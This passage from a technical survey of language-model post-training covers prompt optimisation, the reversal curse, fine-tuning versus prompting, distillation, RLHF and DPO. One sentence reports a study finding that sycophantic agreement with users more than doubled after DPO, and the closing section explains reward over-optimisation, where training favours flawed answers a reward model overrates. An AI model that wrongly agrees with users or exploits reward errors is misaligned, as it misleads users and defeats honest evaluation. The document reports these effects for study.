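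Reasoning may still help a model even though asking for it has little effect. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of asking for it by measuring the gain against two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a *forced* answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

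Many models did not follow the request for a direct answer. Across 29 open models of up to 35B parameters, 43% of the answers requested this way on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and almost two thirds of these long answers contained real reasoning steps. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions it received. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requesting a direct answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. If the long answers already contain the full benefit of reasoning, the prompt can help only on the remaining 21% of questions. A 16.0-point gain on 21% of questions would raise overall accuracy by 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

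Whether gains are measured against requested or forced answers can change which models seem to benefit most. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more under one comparison gained less under the other. Putting five solved questions with answers only before the real one also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested, but raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The short examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked. Forced answers are an imperfect baseline too, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can affect its answer in other ways.

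### Automatic prompt optimisation

People usually improve a prompt by looking at failures and rewriting the instructions. GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, automates this. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a simple prompt. Set aside some of the training problems for comparing prompts, and score the starting prompt on each of them.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool and run the model on a small batch of the other training problems. Record its reasoning, its answers and any feedback in words, such as an error message from a compiler.
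3. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same small batch. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on all the problems set aside.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

In step 2, GEPA chooses prompts in a way that keeps the pool varied. It keeps prompts that score best on at least one set-aside problem, drops those that another prompt beats overall, and more often picks those that lead on many problems. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a problem the others do not. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt so far.

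One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1-mini, the other model in the study, specified that the query should look for what the first document lacked. For example, if the summary gave the population of a parish but the question asked about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

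Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with 24,000 attempts of reinforcement learning, using the group-based kind of RLVR described earlier. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions across documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims across documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
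| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than reinforcement learning on average, but most of that lead came from the two tasks that involve searching through documents. On the other four, the average lead was less than a point, and reinforcement learning scored higher on AIME-2025. The claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and reinforcement learning ended below the starting score. Over its full runs, GEPA averaged 3,936 attempts per task, about a sixth as many as reinforcement learning, and used most of them to score prompts.

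### Later tests of GEPA

GEPA's diagnosis in words may contribute less than the results suggest. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, replaced it with a much simpler search that shows a language model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, tests each prompt and keeps the best one. With GPT-4.1-mini, both methods raised the average score on the same six tasks from 50.2% to 61.1%, but the simple search used 55% fewer attempts.

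The two methods tied on average, but their results differed by task. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 5 points higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. Chen gave the simple search a larger budget on HoVer after a weak first result. With that first result, its average would have been 1.5 points lower. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

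Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On MATH-500, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek gained mainly because it more often finished with a complete answer that the grader could read, while Qwen got more answers right. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where GEPA's gains had been largest in the original study. But Giummarra and colleagues supplied the documents, whereas the original system had to search for them, which left more for a better prompt to fix.

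They also show how easily a search can mistake luck for progress. If none of k prompts is better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain roughly

```
(σ / √n) · √(2 ln k)
```

where n is the number of test problems and σ is the standard deviation of the score difference between the two prompts from problem to problem. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek had an n of 100, a k of 9 and a σ of 18.1 points, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt had gained only 1.3 points during the search, and on new questions it did slightly worse than the original. On MATH-500, the gain during the search was 6.0 points against 3.4 expected from chance, and the improvement held up. In Chen's runs, the simple search chose an IFBench prompt for GPT-4.1-mini that scored 96.7% on the problems used for selection and 51.5% on the test.

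Other results suggest that GEPA can stop well short of the best prompt, so a failed search does not rule out a better one. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. On Web of Lies, a logic task, GEPA raised accuracy from 52.5% to 67.5%, and the trained prompt writer reached 90.1%. The tests on this and a second logic task had fewer than 50 problems each, but the difference is too large to plausibly be noise. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) changed the search to test more revisions in parallel and run fewer full evaluations. Its variants led on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

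### Optimising the prompt and the weights together

The original comparison gave reinforcement learning 24,000 attempts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), of which Agrawal is also a lead author, shows that reinforcement learning can overtake GEPA with more attempts. On CodeIO, where the model must give a program's output, GEPA alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4% after about 280,000 attempts. On a hard version of HoVer, GEPA raised the score from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 19.7%.

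The study's main proposal, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between improving prompts and updating the model's weights. GEPA first finds up to eight good prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps, splitting the attempts at each problem evenly among the prompts. GEPA runs again on the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Fast-Slow Training matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on CodeIO and HoVer, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. Curves fitted to the results put its eventual maximum score 4.4 points higher on CodeIO, 2.9 on mathematics and 7.7 on HoVer.

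Doing one after the other worked less well. Tiwari and colleagues first optimised a prompt, froze it and then ran reinforcement learning. This scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer, almost exactly what reinforcement learning achieved without the prompt, while the joint method scored 43.7% and 22.9%. Giving GEPA a larger budget before training did not help. The reverse order did better. A separate evaluation on 221 HoVer problems, with eight attempts at each, allows a closer comparison:

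| Weights | Prompt | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From joint training | 10.6% |
| From joint training | Original | 11.6% |
| From reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% |
| From joint training | Optimised for the original weights | 17.9% |
| From reinforcement learning alone | Optimised afterwards | 19.3% |
| From joint training | From joint training | 21.2% |

Whether the gains from prompting and training add up depends on how the model got them. In joint training, the prompt and the weights each add 8 or 9 points to a starting score of about 2.6%, and together they add slightly more than the sum. These weights score lower on their own than those from reinforcement learning alone, because the prompts provide part of what the weights would otherwise learn. The gain from a prompt found before training disappears, because reinforcement learning eventually teaches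 the weights the same things, but a prompt added after training still gives about 3 points.

The joint method beats optimising the prompt afterwards by only 1.9 points, or about four problems. It also used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to write the revised prompts, whereas reinforcement learning alone received only rewards. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.2's knowledge. On mathematics, nearly all of the improvement came from changes to the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2% with the original prompt. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which was worse at following instructions than the one they used for the other tasks.

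Prompts helped most directly where the model had almost no successes to learn from. In an artificial task of finding a path through a network, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. Joint training also revised the prompt, using feedback on where each path failed. By around step 50, the model could solve a few problems with the revised prompts, which gave reinforcement learning its first successes to reward.

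## Does a model learn the same from examples in its prompt as from training on them?

Putting text in a model's prompt and training the model on it have different effects, so developers cannot choose between them on cost alone. A model can often draw a conclusion from a sentence in its prompt that it cannot draw after training on that sentence, but training works better for other material.

### The reversal curse

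Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on invented facts, for example that a woman named Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Some facts always put the name before the description, and others always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The largest model, with 175B weights, gave these shares of correct answers to new questions:

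| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset, so training had not measurably taught the models the reversed fact. Larger models did no better, nor did models also trained on other facts in both orders. But the models could reverse a fact when the original sentence was in the prompt.

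GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The likely cause is the training objective. When a model trains on "A is B", it learns to predict B after A. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update stores information about B in the model's representation of A, but that nothing in training causes it to store information about A in the representation of B. Two later results support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model whose training includes filling in missing text, answered about 80% of reversed questions on a task where Llama answered none.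 In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, without reversing the words within names and other chosen phrases. This greatly improved the models' results on reversal tasks.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more systematically. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on documents containing made-up facts or put the documents in its prompt. The prompt contained all the documents, except for the largest sets, where it contained one eighth of them. The test questions required conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them. The model did not see the answer options, and was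 scored as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

On the celebrity facts from the 2023 study, the model scored almost perfectly on reversed questions with the dataset in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it had learned to prefer names that came at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this preference as well as a failure to infer the reversed facts.

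The other datasets replaced familiar words with nonsense words, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew:

- **Comparisons.** The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose between "less" and "more" in the reversed sentence. The prompt again gave better results than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.
- **Syllogisms.** From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning scored above chance, and the prompt scored much higher.
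- **A hierarchy of categories.** About 2,200 short articles described 110 kinds of animals and objects, with real words for them replaced by nonsense. The prompt did moderately better on reversals and syllogisms. It barely helped with held-out categories, for which the articles gave only the parent category and the model had to work out everything else.

The nonsense words may have made prompting look less useful than it is. Prompting's near-perfect score fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrity names with nonsense. Model size also matters. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

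### Training on the model's own inferences

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write out the reversed fact for use as training data. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked it to infer what followed from each document in combination with the others. They then added the resulting text to the training data and fine-tuned as before.

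Adding this text to the training data removed most of fine-tuning's disadvantage. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity facts and better on several other tests. It even improved answers to rephrased questions about facts that the training documents stated directly, but held-out categories remained difficult.

The method writes out conclusions that follow from the original documents, so the model can train on them without any outside facts being added. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the documents, so it doesn't directly train the model on conclusions they leave unstated. The researchers had to use computing power to draw the inferences in advance, but afterwards the model could answer without the documents in its prompt. Similar rewriting can help models learn large bodies of new facts through continued pretraining.

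Splitting the new text so that each sentence became a separate training example also improved results. This may be because, when a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second.

The method works best if one knows roughly which inferences the model will need. The instructions for single sentences included worked examples of reversals, which many of the tests required. The instructions for whole documents asked more generally for all logical consequences.

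Plain fine-tuning did generalise in some cases. In the hierarchy of categories, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, probably because other facts supported the same answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may not learn the reverse from that sentence, but if it also learns that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to associate eagles with birds. Some syllogisms are similar, because a chain of "all" statements links the right words even for a model that only learns associations. The reversal curse is therefore most severe for isolated facts.

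### When fine-tuning beats prompting

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with artificial languages. A grammar produced strings by expanding units into symbols step by step. For example, one unit could become "3 1" or "1 2 3", another could become "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a higher rule set the orders in which these units could appear. The researchers gave 18 open base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 strings from such a language, either as training data or in the prompt, which held as many as fit in the context.

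They then tested whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string ranks above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. With 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 (Llama 3) and 0.78 (Qwen). Among models of about 7B weights, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting, and the gap grew with the number of examples. Prompting scored nearly as high in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

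Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. Prompting with examples and fine-tuning performed equally on these strings, and both worked well only when a single rule had changed. On MNLI, a dataset of English sentence pairs, fine-tuning generalised better to different data, but the researchers found signs that some models had seen MNLI before.

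The two studies differ mainly in the tasks they tested. Fine-tuning on strings from a grammar makes new strings from the same grammar more probable. Reversing a fact requires a prediction that the model was not trained to make, although it follows logically from the training data. With the altered grammars, nothing in the examples indicates which rules will change, so the model could not work out the right answer with either method. The tie on that task therefore doesn't contradict the advantage of prompting on reversals and syllogisms.

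The number of examples also matters. Lampinen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, and the results resembled those for the artificial languages. With few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. As the number grew, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting stayed about the same.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons were unfair to one side, for example by fine-tuning for only one pass over the data. But too little training cannot explain the reversal curse, since GPT-3 answered 96.7% of questions correctly in the trained direction. Both studies also found that prompting works less well when the material is unfamiliar. In the artificial languages, prompting did worst with tokens the models had hardly seen in pretraining. The choice of tokens affected fine-tuning much less.

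### What imitation does to the output distribution

Developers mostly use SFT to teach skills, such as solving mathematical problems, by having a model imitate worked solutions. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe this in terms of a target. At each position, SFT pushes the model towards a distribution that gives the token in the solution a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The push on the score of token k is

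```
push on z_k  ∝  Q_k − p_k
```

where p_k is the model's current probability for the token and Q_k is the target. Suppose a worked solution continues with "hence" at a point where the model would usually write "so":

| Next token | Current probability | Target | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| hence | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| then | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

All three words may be equally good, but training pushes the model hardest away from the one it gives the highest probability. In a large dataset these pushes balance out. If 70% of the solutions use "so" at such points, the model learns to use it about 70% of the time. In a small dataset each situation may occur only once, so no other examples correct the push. The model can then become overconfident and stop using valid alternatives.

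To reduce this effect, Xie and colleagues replace the strict target with a mixture:

```
Q = γ · (the token in the solution) + (1 − γ) · (a distribution over alternatives)
```

A small γ weakens the imitation. Several existing methods set γ to the model's own probability for the token, which protects what the model has already learned. But a token may have a low probability either because it is an arbitrary choice of words or because it is what the model needs to learn. Xie and colleagues therefore take the alternatives partly from a stronger model, whose predictions help distinguish the two cases. Their version did better than the other forms of SFT they tested across ten combinations of model and dataset.

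### Large gains from a thousand solutions

Two projects in early 2025 showed that a model can improve a lot by imitating a small number of examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with long reasoning written by a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The number of problems the model solved on AIME24, a 30-problem set from a 2024 mathematics competition, rose from 8 (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%).

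Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same model on 817 examples and raised its AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. They measured the starting model differently, averaging over 16 sampled answers per problem, so the two gains are not directly comparable. The model also improved on problems unlike its training data. On recent problems from a Chinese high school competition, written in Chinese, its score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the training examples contained no Chinese problems.

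Both teams think the model already had the necessary knowledge from pretraining and that the examples taught it to reason at length. Several findings support this explanation:

- An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 data to be correct. The model can hardly have gained its new accuracy by learning right answers from them.
- Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining included less good mathematical text, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24.
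- Training on all 59,000 questions from which Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen their 1,000 solved just one more AIME24 problem.
- Better examples in the LIMO study led to longer answers with more words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a new approach.

The last finding suggests how a few examples can have such a large effect. If a model becomes more likely to check a result instead of stopping, this small change adds much useful reasoning to its context. Muennighoff and colleagues also produced this effect without further training. When the model tried to finish its reasoning, their program removed the end marker and added "Wait". Doing this repeatedly raised the AIME24 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved.

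But choosing those thousand or so examples took a lot of work. The LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems, used strong models to remove the easier ones and examined solutions by hand. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions at random, their model solved 11 of the AIME24 problems instead of 15. Training on more data can even make a model perform worse if it learns worse habits from that data. Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 ordinary solutions from another dataset, and its AIME24 score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

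The results may also depend on model size. *LIMR* (2025) selected 1,389 problems for reinforcement learning (RL) and concluded that RL can be a better choice than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for smaller models when data is scarce.

### What a stronger model adds

The worked solutions in s1 came from a stronger model, which makes this a case of distillation. Larger distillation projects have gone further with models of the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues collected these scores, in percent, for models built on Qwen2.5-32B:

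| Model | Training examples | AIME24 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none for reasoning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, while Bespoke-32B learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Teacher quality probably explains part of the 20-point gap between them on AIME24, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

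*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. An early version, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning before it, and its score on AIME24 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned several smaller models on answers from the finished R1. For comparison, it also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32B Qwen base model. That model did about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME24, and far worse than the 32B Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's answers, which scored 72.6%.

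So for a small model, imitating a strong teacher worked better than learning from its own attempts. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning was unequal, though, because the teacher had also learned through reinforcement learning, and had started from a much larger base model that could find strategies the small model rarely or never produced. Distillation passed those strategies on to the small model. SFT on solutions from a strong model has since become a common way to train reasoning models of up to about 32B weights, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

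Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show that the content of the solutions used for training matters even when they are all correct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math on its own correct answers to the MATH training problems. Accuracy on those problems rose by 10.7 points, but on new problems it rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct answers from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning. This raised its accuracy on new problems to 74.2%, almost the same as the copy's 74.8%.

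Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean wider coverage. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on a teacher's solutions, using only questions the small model could already solve at least occasionally. These solutions could teach it a better way of reasoning but little new mathematics. They compared it with DeepSeek's distilled model, which was reportedly trained on 800,000 of R1's answers. Both models became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's had meaningfully wider coverage. The model trained by Kim and colleagues improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest.

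Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. The comparison supports this but does not prove it, because DeepSeek's model probably also had far more training data. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the broader explanation that distillation can widen coverage by giving a model access to solution paths it would not have sampled.

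A distilled model also takes on its teacher's way of reasoning. *ReJump* (2025) compared the structure of reasoning on MATH-500 and on Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. In most cases, the distilled models' reasoning was closer to the teacher's than to their base model's. Each solution they tried was less likely to succeed than the base model's, but they tried more solutions and reached more correct final answers. Some of the gain from distillation therefore comes from trying more solutions.

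### The best SFT score and the best start for reinforcement learning

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning, starting from the SFT version that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that this version may not be the best one after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights and measured their average scores on seven mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

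Repeating the same SFT data was one cause of the mismatch. The SFT score of Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept rising for up to four passes over its examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Short solutions also raised the SFT score quickly, because they resembled what the model already wrote, but they led to a worse result after reinforcement learning than a random selection did. For Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly improved the score at first but lowered the final result. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

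A simplified example shows why a model with a lower score can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Suppose model A solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem in 40% of its attempts. A has the higher pass@1, at 50%. But reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group can't improve A, because all of A's answers to a given problem receive the same reward. B can still improve because it produces both right and wrong answers to almost every problem. Its pass@64 is nearly 100%, compared with 50% for A.

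Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT was indeed a much better guide. The table shows how well each measure predicted the ranking of models after reinforcement learning, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| What varied during SFT | Model | Prediction from pass@1 | Prediction from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
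| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

When the models trained on examples from the same source, the loss on held-out solutions predicted the ranking about as well as pass@64. A rising loss meant that a model had started to overfit, even while its test scores were still improving. The loss did not work for comparing different datasets, because some solutions are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to the model's potential. These results concern mathematics and one type of reinforcement learning, so the best measure may differ for other tasks.

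## What does training on human preferences do to capability?

Preference training only requires someone to compare two answers and pick the better one, which is often easier than writing the good answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning. But each choice carries at most one bit of information, so it is not obvious how such training could give a model a new ability.

### From comparisons to a reward

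OpenAI's InstructGPT made the standard procedure widely known. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked answers that the models had written. The team used the rankings to train a reward model to score answers.
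3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made answers with high scores more likely.

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))
```

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

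The third step maximises the objective for reinforcement learning given earlier, with the reward model's score as the reward. The KL penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the answers close to the kind on which the reward model learned to judge. This problem has an exact solution:

```
π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose a model gives a rambling answer 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. With a β of 0.5, the probability of the clear answer rises to 45%, and with a β of 0.1 it rises above 99.9%. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, its probability remains zero.

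### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same solution and rearrange it to give the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons directly, by minimising

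```
loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_start(y_w | x) ]
             − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_start(y_l | x) ] )
```

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The model being trained does not have to write the answers, so the pairs can come from any source, including stronger models.

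### Better answers from the same knowledge

Changing the probabilities of answers a model can already give can make it much more useful. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, so prompting closed part of the gap. InstructGPT also followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data, which suggests that it had learned to follow instructions in general and applied this to knowledge from pretraining.

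Contractors' ratings are close to what the training optimised, so tests with checkable answers are better evidence about capability. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared SFT and DPO versions of models trained for formal reasoning. At 4B, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved only 25 that the SFT version never did, and the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version never did. But DPO made correct answers more consistent across attempts, at 9B and 27B as well, so its effect was close to pure sharpening.

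Preference data can improve capability when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired preferred answers from a 32B Qwen3 model with rejected answers from a 0.6B one. DPO on these pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and coding, even though imitating the stronger answers no longer helped. The DPO version of the 7B model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the SFT version, although the SFT version caught up on some tests that reinforcement learning targeted directly. Part of the DPO version's advantage therefore lay in skills that reinforcement learning did not improve.

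However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo-3-7B wrongly agrees with users more than doubled after this same stage, DPO, and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an *alignment tax*. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the training greatly reduced the losses, and contractors liked the answers no less.

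The effect depends on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports severe losses in small models' average accuracy over seven tests. Models with 13B and 52B parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, but scored about the same as before when it also contained examples. Preference training probably taught the models what a question was asking for, something that examples in the prompt could already show them. TriviaQA, which measures factual recall, was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

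Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the tax during training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. As OpenLLaMA-3B's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while its common-sense scores rose and then fell. They compared the model with a copy that had already gone through SFT, so the losses came from the preference stage alone. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 combines the effects of SFT and preference training.

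Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off between reward and lost ability:

```
θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after
```

α ranges from 0 to 1, and a larger value keeps more of the preference training. This simple method did better than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and training only a LoRA adapter.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

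A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some answers. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training keeps raising the learned reward while real quality falls. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how. A model can give a good, a mediocre or a flawed answer, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare flawed one. The solution given above then produces these results:

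| Training | Good | Mediocre | Flawed | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.2 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.05 | 30.8% | 0.6% | 68.6% | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Mild optimisation against a reward model mostly favours good answers over mediocre ones, but stronger optimisation favours answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer doesn't have this effect, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

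To measure over-optimisation, researchers often let a large reward model stand in for people and train smaller ones on its judgements. Experiments of this kind in 2023 found that true reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data:

```
largest gain in true reward  ∝  √( min( log M, K ) )
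```

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond a K of about log M, more optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The formula fitted experiments with a 70B judge and reward models of 0.6B to 4B very well. However, these experiments selected or reweighted answers instead of training the model that wrote them. The formula implies that increasing only the number of comparisons, from 10,000 to a million, raises the possible gain by just 22%.

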